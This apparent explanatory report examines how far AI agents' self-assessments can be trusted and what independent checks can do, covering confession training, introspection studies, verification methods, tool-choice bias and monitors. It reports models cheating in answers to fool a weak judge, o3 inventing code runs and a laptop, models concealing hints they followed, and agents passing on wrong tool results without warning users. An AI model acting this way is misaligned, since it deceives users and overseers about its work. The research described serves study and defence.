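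Telling the reviewer to look for bugs worked well in another case, where a repair was supposed to make a book's identifier appear in search results. The ordinary reviewer put its confidence in the repair at 85%. The bug-hunting reviewer correctly noticed that a later function would drop the identifier again, and put its confidence at 25%. For Gemini and Claude, this instruction lowered confidence more on failed repairs than on successful ones. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered confidence equally on both, which an operator could achieve by subtracting a fixed amount.

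Agreement between the models was misleading. Before the work began, the three models gave the same verdict on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared verdicts were right. Goldman's warning about experts with a common source seems to apply even to models from rival companies.

Forecasts made during the work were no better. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. It fell by 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 in runs that failed, so a sudden loss of confidence was no reason to stop a run. When Barkan and colleagues asked for a forecast after every tool call in software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models instead became more confident as they went along. The results may differ because Barkan's team questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour's gave the record of the work so far to a fresh copy. The models and the tasks also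 differed.

All of these were programming tasks with tests that determined success, and the models failed most of Kaddour's tasks. An agent that usually succeeds has less room to be overconfident. But a data analysis gives the agent fewer signs of failure than code that crashes, so the analyst has little reason to expect the agent's forecasts to be better for her report.

She will probably learn more by asking about particular claims than by asking how good the agent is at transport studies. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested how well models estimate probabilities for individual cases. A model's rating of its own skill at a task was a comparatively poor guide to its performance. Within a task, though, models were often more accurate on the cases where their estimates were closer to 0% or 100%, even when the estimates were badly calibrated.

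### Training a model to confess

A model may have information about a shortcut it took and leave it out of its answer because the answer has to please. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking, the company's reasoning model at the time, to disclose such information separately from its answer.

1. The model answers a request as usual, and training rewards the answer for everything developers normally want, such as correctness, style and safety.
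2. A system message then asks for a confession, which is a separate report on that answer.
3. The confession lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any doubts or hard judgement calls.
4. A second model scores the confession for honesty alone, by how complete the list is, how accurate the assessment is and how well it covers the doubts.
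5. That score affects only the confession. Admitting a violation can't lower the reward for the answer, and hiding one can't raise it.

In one example, the user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence. The first sentence, marked 12, has 11 words. In its confession, the model reported that it had missed the word counts despite the labels.

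The scoring model usually can't determine whether the answer broke a rule, since a developer who knew could penalise the violation directly. OpenAI thinks the method works anyway because a model can generally give a true account with evidence more easily than it can invent a consistent false one. In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately had both answers and confessions scored by a weak judge that the model could fool. The model learned to cheat in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate and by the end reported nearly every failure.

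OpenAI reports that in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the chance of the model breaking an instruction and then not confessing averaged 4.4%. The wording suggests that this is a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong, rather than a share of violations. The model would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations if it broke instructions in half the cases, and 22% if it broke them in a fifth.

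Almost all the misses came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. This is encouraging about the model's honesty, but it makes confessions much less helpful in the bus lane example. An agent that lost a year of data in a table join would report in good faith that it had used the full dataset. If it had read "journeys" as bus trips, its list of instructions would contain the wrong task, and it would report full compliance. The confession would be most useful for revealing things the agent did on purpose, such as dropping slow trips to get a clean result or skipping the costs.

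OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and says it used little training data. The same weights produce the answer and the confession, so training one could affect the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this problem by putting the honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model does its main work. It also describes an earlier experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models then became more willing to admit to hidden goals in adversarial tests, which suggests that confessing may be partly a general habit.

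### Can a model observe its own states?

All of this assumes that the model has some access to what happened inside it. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a plausible but wrong account of how it did addition. Experiments on introspection test whether a model's account of itself is ever more accurate than that.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as whether the second letter of its reply would be a vowel. They trained a second model on the same data to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model still predicted itself better, so it seems to have used information that the second lacked. The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) found no such advantage when models judged grammar. A model's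 answers matched its own internal word probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best settings, and almost never claimed to detect an injected thought when there was none. In the successful cases, it reported the injected thought before it had written anything about the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the thought from its own text.

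In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also planted the word's concept in the model's earlier activations, it more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes made up a reason for it. So the model's answer depended partly on its earlier internal states, which introspection requires. The experiment also shows that the answer can be false even when it is sincere and causally connected to those states.

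Kaddour and colleagues cite this work as a possible basis for self-assessment. Their own forecasts hardly tested it, since a fresh copy of the model judged the repair from outside, much as a colleague with the same education would. In any case, detecting one in five strong, artificial signals falls far short of identifying why the agent picked the roadside sensors, so its own account can't be the only evidence of its motives.

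### Lies, honest mistakes and gaps in self-knowledge

Suppose the agent reports that it used all twelve months of data, but it used only nine. If it had registered that three months were missing and wrote the sentence to get a better rating, it lied, or did something close enough to lying for the analyst's purposes. If a faulty join dropped the months and the agent never registered the loss, it made an honest mistake. Even with all twelve months and a correct estimate, the agent may have a gap in self-knowledge and be wrong about how sure it should be or why it chose that dataset.

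Honest mistakes and deliberate deception are hard to tell apart from outside. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found that GPT-4 would give a wrong answer and then make up facts to support it. When asked about those claims separately, it could identify 87% of them as false. The model had the information to recognize most of these errors, so they weren't quite honest mistakes, but there is no sign that it planned to deceive anyone.

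Omissions are just as hard to classify. Models that follow a misleading hint often mention it in their reasoning but not in their answers, and Young found that how often they do this depends on the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, models acknowledged following it in both places 59% of the time, but when it was an answer they weren't supposed to have, they mentioned it only in their reasoning 63% of the time. Young guesses that this apparent concealment is a by-product of training, in which models learned to leave out of their answers whatever might look bad.

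The distinction matters because lying, honest mistakes and gaps in self-knowledge have different remedies. Confession training, or a system that doesn't reward the agent for hiding problems, can reduce lying. Neither can reveal an honest mistake, because the agent doesn't know it made one. To find the mistake, the agent needs new information, such as a count of rows before and after each join. When the agent lacks self-knowledge, the analyst can still use its statements about the world but should disregard its account of its motives. An operator can use past results to partly correct the agent's confidence figures.

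Helping an agent notice more of its errors may improve its reports more than making it more honest about them, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose one report in five contains a serious error, and the agent notices half of these errors, admits 90% of those it notices, and raises no false alarms. When it reports no problems, the chance of a serious error is still about 12%. Perfect honesty would reduce that only to 11%. If the agent instead noticed 90% of its errors and still admitted 90% of those, the chance would fall to between 4% and 5%.

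As with written reasoning, an agent's admission of a problem is much stronger evidence than its silence, because it has little reason to invent a problem. If the agent writes that it found no problems, the analyst learns something about its honesty but little about the bus lanes.

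## The case for independent checks

If an agent loses a year of data in a table join, counting the rows before and after the join would reveal the loss, whether or not the agent is honest or well calibrated. The count is a simple form of verification, which means testing a step or result without relying on the model's own account. People who take this approach furthest treat everything a model writes as a proposal and think only verification can justify acting on it.

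### A model proposes and critics decide

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes language models as sources of approximate knowledge that can suggest good plans but can't guarantee them. The paper's LLM-Modulo framework puts the model in a loop with outside checkers called critics.

1. The user and the model fill the gaps in the request.
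2. The model proposes a plan.
3. Software, often with a model's help, translates the plan into the format each critic needs.
4. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether the plan stays within budget. Soft critics assess things like style, and may be language models themselves.
5. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system returns it. If not, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt and the model tries again.

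This system can't return a plan that a hard critic has rejected, though it may fail to find any plan. That would suit the analyst, since a neat report that is wrong is harder for her to deal with than an agent that gives up.

One test was Blocks World, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a required order. GPT-4 alone produced a correct plan about 35% of the time. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from a plan-checking program, it succeeded 82% of the time. When the team disguised the names of the objects and actions, the success rate with feedback was only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed a plausible plan. Even then, every plan the system returned had passed the checker.

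GPT-4 did worse at colouring graphs when it checked its own answers than when it didn't. Kambhampati's group asked it to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points had the same colour, and then to check its colourings. It failed to recognise some correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones. Checking a colouring is in principle much easier than finding one, but it wasn't easier for GPT-4.

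These experiments used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The claim that language models can't plan looks much weaker now, but the case for checking doesn't depend on that claim. A better model makes fewer bad proposals, so checks find fewer errors, but the analyst still can't tell just by reading her report whether it is one of the bad ones.

### When checking is easier than doing

Independent checks are most attractive when checking an answer takes much less work than producing it, because an easy, reliable test makes an unreliable source of answers acceptable. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives the example of a sudoku, which takes much longer to solve than to check. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) makes a similar point about differential equations. A student can guess a solution by any dubious method, then substitute it into the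 equation to see whether it works.

Some work takes about as long to check as to do. Wei's examples include following someone else's data-processing code, which is a large part of what the analyst would have to check. Other claims take far longer to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. The recommendation that the city extend the lanes is closer to the diet than to a sudoku, whose solution is quick to check.

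| Part of the bus-lane task | A possible check | Does it cost less than the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting "journeys" | The agent states its reading and the analyst confirms it | Yes, but only she can do it |
| Joining and cleaning data | Count rows and months before and after each step | Yes |
| Calculating the average | Recalculate it with separate code | Yes |
| Separating the lanes' effect from the roadworks' | Run the same method on roads without new lanes, where it should find no effect | Only partly, since someone has to choose comparable roads |
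| Recommending an extension | Build it and measure the result | No |

Preparation can make checking easier. Wei points out that anyone with the answer key can grade a competition problem instantly, and that good test cases save people from reading code line by line. Before the agent starts, the analyst could look up how many bus trips the city recorded last March, then check whether the agent's cleaned data give the same number.

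Wei also proposes a "verifier's law", that AI is easier to train on tasks whose results are easier to verify. His evidence is mostly that AI systems have solved the popular benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to score. If he is right, agents will probably improve fastest at the parts of the bus-lane task that are already easy to check, and a larger share of the remaining errors will be in the comparison and the recommendation.

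An agent's explanation can make its answer easier to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Suppose an AI system claims that there is a way through a maze. If it highlights a path, a person can confirm the claim by following the path, regardless of how the system found it. A list of the features that most influenced the system would not let them do this. A highlighted path that runs through a wall doesn't disprove the claim, though, because there may be another way out.

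Fok and Weld sorted 29 published experiments by whether the AI's explanation allowed people to verify its answer. In the five where it did, people and AI together outperformed either alone. In the other 24, the explanation either gave no such benefit or added nothing clear beyond showing the AI's answer and confidence. The results were already public when Fok and Weld sorted the studies, so the match between verifiability and benefit may be closer than if they had predicted the results in advance.

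An argument for an answer is not an independent check on it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people answers to hard exam problems. Half of the answers were wrong. People accepted 57% of the answers when they saw no explanation and 66% when they saw an argument for the answer. When they saw arguments for and against it, they again accepted 57% and were slightly more accurate than with no explanation. With 25 people in each group, the differences could easily be due to chance. The analyst would do better to ask the agent for things she can test, such as row counts and the query behind each figure.

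### What tests establish

A software test runs the code on a chosen case and compares the result with what the test writer expected. Passing shows that the code behaves as expected on that case. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repairs to open-source software, uses some tests that should pass only after a correct repair and others that check whether the repair has broken anything else.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, each reviewed by at least six engineers. At least 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the problem description. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one test imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In 18.8%,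 the tests covered work that the description didn't ask for, such as fixing two other bugs that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, so the share of flawed problems is probably lower in the whole benchmark than in this sample. The flawed problems it found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500. Its finding also doesn't mean that most failed repairs were right, because OpenAI checked whether the tests could reject correct work, not whether they had. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers reviewed rejected repairs for 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid repair for only one of them.

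Tests can also accept bad work, which is the more dangerous mistake for someone who relies on the result. Some of the repairs that METR's maintainers rejected had passed the tests but broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem, while others were just poorly written. OpenAI first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass.

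For the bus lanes, a test might confirm that the final table contains twelve months. This would catch a missing year but not the wrong twelve months. The analyst's tests will usually cover the mistakes she has thought of, so it helps to write some after looking at how earlier reports failed.

### What a formal proof establishes

Mathematics has a much stronger check. Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model can write a statement and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from definitions, assumptions or earlier results. An author can mark a gap in the proof with the word "sorry". OpenAI released Lean proofs for ten open problems in August 2026, and Quartz (2026) reported that they contained no "sorry".

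According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the same model found the arguments, helped people write them up, and then translated them into Lean. This overlap would be worrying with most checks, but it matters less here because Lean's kernel applies the same rules to every proof, however fluently it is written.

The kernel could have a bug. TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier*, from a project that collects problems for theorem-proving software, recommends relying on a weak system that checks only small steps, because that leaves people less to take on trust. Any checker could itself need checking, and the paper concludes that only empirical testing can end this regress. So even formal proof depends on a track record, though a very good one.

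Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one somebody meant to prove. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. Someone who forgets this can write a formula that looks right but means something else. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion can be proved from them. Lean would accept a proof that every whole number that is both even and odd is greater than a million, because no such number exists.

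A person therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, which *AI for Mathematics* calls semantic review. This is often quicker than reading the proof, but the reviewer also has to check the definitions the statement uses. If the same model wrote the statement and the proof, one misunderstanding could affect both without causing any error in Lean.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company selected them after giving the model about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

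The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. A complete Lean proof would have exposed such an error. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* lists problems with their statements, hypotheses and citations as well as their proofs. Lean would help much less with the problems outside the proofs, because it can't tell whether an author has chosen the right hypotheses or cited the right paper.

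Lean could check little of the bus-lane report. A proof could show that a program calculates a weighted average as specified, but it could not show that the roadworks had no effect on journey times.

### Grading each step

A grader can still check the agent's work one step at a time. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, made this approach well known. People labelled about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions to maths problems, and the team trained a model to predict whether each step was correct. The team scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities for its steps, so one doubtful step sharply reduces the score. Ten steps at 98% each would give 82%, while nine at 99% and one at 50% would give 46%.

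The team then had the grader choose the best of many attempted solutions to each problem. Its choices were right 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a grader trained only on final answers and 70% for a majority vote.

Researchers have since applied step grading to tasks with less clearly defined steps, with more modest results. In *PRO-Step*, for example, more than a quarter of the runs that ended in a correct answer still contained a flawed step, even with step grading.

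A good grade shows only that a step looked right to the grader, given the text before it. Grading steps helps catch a bad formula or an unjustified filter, but it helps less when each step is reasonable and the steps don't fit together, as in the comparison of a school term with a school holiday. A grader also can't mark a step that the agent left out. For the analyst's purposes, the grader should also see the action log, so that it can compare the query the agent described with the one the agent ran.

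### Expert review

Experts can assess things that no test covers, including whether a result answers the right question. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). GPT-5 had found existing papers, so checking every line of their proofs would not have revealed the mistake.

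Research is a good test of expert review because it has few other checks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general failure rate, and an author who has already answered a question may be hard to please. Still, code that ran from start to finish was not enough to satisfy the people who knew the problem best.

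Experts also disagree. When METR asked current maintainers to review 47 human-written repairs that their projects had already accepted, without telling them where the repairs came from, they accepted 68%. Most of the disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches, since the maintainers judged about 85% of these repairs to be at least 80% of the way to acceptable. METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the agents' passing repairs already adjusts for this disagreement. A city that asked one transport expert to review one report would have no such adjustment, so it should pay more attention to the expert's reasons than to the verdict.

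Reviewers need something they can inspect. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out some or all of a research project. Of these, 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution records that a reviewer would need to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method for checking that a result was new. The paper calls this the verification gap. Its coders agreed less about novelty checks than about released files, so the novelty figure is less certain.

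Nine of the systems could act on their own results without waiting for a person. For seven of them, the feedback was only a mechanical re-run. For an eighth, the only evidence of a real check was its developers' claim. Only the ninth, which was built before language-model agents, had outside validation in its loop. It confirmed its results with physical measurements.

Public material can also be too hard to check in practice. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read one of the October manuscripts, which was on one of the colleague's favourite problems. He found it so hard to follow that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. Such a reader can't tell whether the result is wrong or only badly explained.

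### Model judges

A second language model, acting as a judge, can review every report in minutes and assess things that a test can't. Its value depends on how many errors it catches and how often it raises false alarms. Suppose that 10 of every 100 reports are wrong and that a judge flags 10% of the correct ones. The table compares a judge that catches 80% of the wrong reports with one that catches only 30% because it shares many of the agent's blind spots.

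| Out of 100 reports | Catches 80% | Catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reports that pass | 2 | 7 |
| Right reports that pass | 81 | 81 |
| Share of passed reports that are wrong | 2.4% | 8.0% |
| Right reports flagged by mistake | 9 | 9 |

A report that passes the better judge is about a quarter as likely to contain an error as it was before the check. A pass from the other judge barely changes that likelihood, and three-quarters of that judge's warnings are false alarms. Both judges approve most reports, so an operator that counted only approvals might not notice the difference. The operator would have to plant known errors and count how many each judge caught.

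Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem if they all miss the same errors. Suppose the weaker judge catches only 30% of errors because half of them come from an assumption it shares with the agent, and it catches 60% of the rest. A panel of similar judges might eventually catch every error in that second half. Five wrong reports would still pass, and even if the panel raised no false alarms, about 5% of the reports it approved would be wrong. TPTP similarly notes that systems that verify one another may all be right or all be wrong.

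Different models share many errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among three wrong options would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Most of the questions were short and had fixed answers, so the figure may be different for long reports. But the three models Kaddour and colleagues tested mostly agreed on wrong forecasts about software repairs, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to such questions.

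Model reviewers can still be useful. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, agents that could run the tests and inspect the code found 200 broken tasks, with a researcher making the final decision on each. Human engineers reviewing the same shortlist found 249. There was no task on the shortlist that the engineers mostly considered sound, so false alarms seem to have been rare. The agents were weakest at noticing tests that checked too little, an error of omission like the missing costs in the bus-lane report. Engineers reported this as the main problem more than twice as often as the agents did.

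A model's verdict is hardest to use where nobody can check it. When the mathematician in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent October results, the model called it "a serious hallucination". The model may have caught a real error, or it may have been a weaker model that failed to follow a correct proof. Kambhampati's short piece *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) warns that people more easily mistake a language model for a competent critic in tasks where no sound verifier exists, because nothing exposes its bad criticisms.

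The analyst can partly avoid this by asking the judge for evidence with every objection. "The comparison may be flawed" is hard to check, but she can quickly check whether "the March file has no rows after the 12th." This lets her dismiss false alarms quickly, but it doesn't reveal errors the judge misses. To catch more of those, the operator can give the judge different evidence from the agent's, such as ticket data when the agent used roadside sensors. This will probably help more than having another company's model judge the same report.

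### Does checking remove the benefit of delegating?

The effort of checking everything is a serious objection only where a check takes nearly as much work as the original task. If the analyst has to repeat the whole analysis to check it, for example, she might as well have done it herself.

Suppose the task would take her *D* hours, a check takes *V* hours, and the agent's report is bad with probability *p*. If the check always identifies a bad report and she then does the work herself, delegating takes her *V* + *pD* hours on average. That saves time whenever

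*V* < (1 − *p*)*D*

Suppose someone gives an AI a task that would take her eight hours, checks its report, and does the task herself if the report is bad. If 10% of reports are bad, she saves time on average when the check takes less than 7.2 hours. If half are bad, the check has to take less than four hours. Real checks miss some errors, so she also has to consider how much harm a missed error could do.

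Automating checks reduces *V* further. Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately keep people out of the cycle of proposals and objections. In their framework, experts help build the critics once for each kind of task, and the user clarifies the request once for each problem. An operator could likewise write checks for row counts, date ranges and units once, then run them on every city's reports with almost no extra effort.

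Kambhampati and colleagues also want to keep people out because someone who keeps telling a model to try again until it gets the right answer may be supplying that answer. The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic in the same way, by responding to unconscious cues from the people watching him. If the analyst asked for new versions until one showed that the lanes had worked, the agent's final report would mostly reflect what she hoped to find.

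Sampling is the other way to save time, but it catches widespread errors more reliably than isolated ones. Suppose a report contains 40 figures and the analyst checks 10 at random. If four of the 40 are wrong, she has a 70% chance of finding at least one. If only one is wrong, the chance is 25%. So sampling is a reasonable way to detect careless work throughout a report, but it will probably miss a single bad filter that reverses the conclusion. An operator that fully checks a random sample of reports will get a good estimate of how often the agent fails, which makes the agent's track record more trustworthy, but it won't learn whether this analyst's report is one of the failures.

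Automation and sampling can't verify the recommendation to extend the lanes, because the evidence doesn't exist yet. On the strict view, the analyst should treat it as a suggestion and leave the decision to people who can weigh the drawbacks and answer for the result. She could also make the recommendation easier to check by proposing a trial extension on one road, with the measure of success and the comparison roads chosen before it opens.

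## Choosing tools and reporting their results

The agent gets nearly everything it reports about the city's buses through tools. It often uses the same tools for the row counts and recalculations that might expose a mistake. Using a tool involves five decisions, and each tends to go wrong in a different way.

| Decision | Typical failure | In the bus-lane task |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to call a tool | The model answers from memory or invents a result | It writes that the lanes cut journey times by a tenth without querying the city's data |
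| Which tool to call | It picks one for its description or its place in the list | It uses the first sensor service listed, though the bus location records suit the question better |
| What inputs to give it | The call is valid but asks for the wrong thing | It requests trips in one direction instead of both |
| How to read the result | It treats a wrong or partial result as sound | The database returns at most 10,000 rows, and the agent averages them as if they were the whole year |
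| What to tell the user | It leaves out a problem or a choice that matters to her | A query fails, the agent uses an older file, and the report doesn't mention it |

### Choosing between tools

A model usually sees only a tool's name, description and list of accepted inputs, all written by the tool's supplier. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, tested how much the description matters by offering models two copies of the same tool. They added a sentence to one copy's description saying that the tool was the most effective function for the purpose and that models should call it whenever possible. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used the edited copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%.

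Milder edits to a tool's description also affected which tool the models used. GPT-4.1 used a copy described as "developed by Google" in 66.7% of cases and the original in 46.5% (it could call both). Famous names did not sway the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, but the claim of effectiveness swayed it about as strongly as it did GPT-4.1. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool listed in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, so the team ran its other comparisons in both orders.

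Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, looked for favouritism among real services from different providers. They assembled ten groups of five interchangeable services, such as weather forecasts, with 100 requests for each group. Seven models handled every request five times, with the list rotated so that each service came first once. A model with no favourites would choose each service 20% of the time. The team measured the distance from that even split as

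δ = ½ Σ |*Pᵢ* − 1/*K*|

where *K* is the number of services and *Pᵢ* is the share of choices that went to service *i*. If one service gets 60% of the choices and the other four get 10% each, δ is 0.4, which means that 40% of the choices would have to move to make the split even. The team calculated δ for services and again for positions in the list, then averaged the two. The averages ran from 0.25 for Qwen3 235B to 0.38 for GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

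Models tended to choose services whose descriptions closely matched the request, but the measured features explained less than 40% of the variation. Exposure in training also affected their choices. Qwen3-8B chose one service 0.6% of the time before training on about 3.5 million tokens full of that service's details, and 12.8% of the time afterward.

In both experiments the options did the same job, so a biased choice was unfair to providers but seldom harmed the user. Bias harms users when the options differ in quality and their descriptions don't show the difference. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

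Blankenstein's team proposes having a small model list the services that can do the job, then picking one at random. In tests, the small model listed 89% of the suitable services and almost never an unsuitable one. This approach works well for weather forecasts but poorly for the bus lanes, because the city's datasets aren't interchangeable. The operator would do better to write down which dataset suits which question. It could also run the agent with the datasets listed in several orders and tell the analyst if the conclusion changes.

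A model that chooses the right tool can still give it the wrong inputs. The tests by Faghih and colleagues needed only one simple function, yet GPT-4.1 made a correct call to either copy in about 80% of cases. A strict answer key may account for some of the failures. Software can reject a badly formatted date, but it will still run a query for March of the wrong year.

### Results that no tool returned

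In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so. When questioned, the model defended its claims by making up more details, including a laptop on which it said it had run the code.

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked whether training a model to reason makes such inventions more common. For 296 tools, they generated requests that a model could answer only with the matching tool, such as one for the current time in a particular village, and then withheld that tool. The right response was to admit that the tool was missing.

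| Qwen2.5-7B | Invented tool use, no tool on offer | Invented or misused a tool, irrelevant tool on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Trained to use tools without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Trained to reason, then use tools | 90.2% | 100% |

Training on maths problems without tools also raised the rates. Yin's team concludes that the reasoning step is more closely linked to the increase than reinforcement learning in general is. The table doesn't quite separate the two, because the model that reasoned also learned its training task much better. Its average reward rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other version reached only 0.28. Some of the extra invention might have come from the reasoning model learning more thoroughly that tool calls earn rewards.

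The 90% figure is also a poor guide to other models. When Qwen3-32B had no tool, turning on its thinking mode raised its rate of invention from 5.1% to 8.8%. When it was offered an irrelevant tool, the rate was close to 50% with thinking on or off.

### Wrong results that the agent passes on

A real tool can return a wrong answer, and the agent then has to decide whether to believe it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tampered with the results that three tools returned to 14 models. They rewrote web search results to contain a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. They put a false claim into document summaries written by a second model. In the output of a code tool, they multiplied or divided every number by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign for half of the problems.

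| Tool | Wrong result appeared in the final answer | Same, on items the model got right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by a second model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

People give agents a search engine so that they can learn things their training didn't cover, so the first column of figures doesn't by itself prove bad judgement. Each question also had one fixed wrong answer, so searching again would tend to confirm it. The last column is more worrying because OpenAI's models in this test solved between 85% and 94% of the sums unaided, but gave up the right answer on roughly half or more of those when the tool returned a wrong one. On a smaller set of search questions, four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, also adopted about half of the wrong results.

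When six of the models received the same altered numbers from the user instead of the code tool, they adopted 1.8% of them, compared with 40.2% when the numbers came from the tool. There was no such gap for search. The user and code-tool set-ups differed in other ways, including whether the model could call a tool, but the gap is large enough to suggest that models are unusually likely to accept code output.

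Agents often noted a problem in their reasoning but rarely warned the user. Two Qwen models with visible reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the code runs in which they reported the wrong number, and in most of those runs they had also written down the right one. Across search and code, the final answer warned the user in only 4.2% of the runs that passed on a wrong result, or 1.5% excluding Muse Glimmer, which disclosed problems with its searches unusually often. An agent analysing the bus lanes could similarly write in its reasoning that a four-minute trip across the city looks too short, then report an average of four minutes without a warning.

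Instructions helped a little. Telling models to check conflicting results with further tool calls lowered adoption from 40% to 30% for code and from 75% to 70% for search, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools worked. Labelling search results as unreliable also lowered adoption to 70%. Operators can easily add such an instruction, but they shouldn't expect it to make up for a bad tool.

### Choices the user never hears about

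An agent can also leave defensible choices out of its report. Dropping incomplete trips may be reasonable, but it changes which journeys the average describes, and the analyst can't object to a choice she hasn't heard about. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgentMonBench, which tests whether a second model acting as a monitor can find such choices and the evidence for them. The benchmark covers software work and has three parts, with 100 examples each.

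- **SpecGAP** deletes requirements from a task document. The monitor has to find behaviour in the finished code that the document no longer settles, such as how to score unanswered questions.
- **SilentSwap** leaves the document alone but changes five behaviours in the code without making any existing test fail. One change might replace exact matching with a looser measure of similarity.
- **FeedbackTrace** uses real sessions with coding agents and cuts each record just before the user objects to something. The monitor has to identify the decision that the user should have had a chance to confirm.

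On SilentSwap, the eight monitors scored between 0.125 and 0.69 out of 1 for understanding what had changed, even though their instructions gave the exact number of changes. On FeedbackTrace, the best monitors cited a correct piece of evidence in 55% of sessions. Sun's team then used software to group related actions and link them before the monitor read the record, which raised the best result to 61%.

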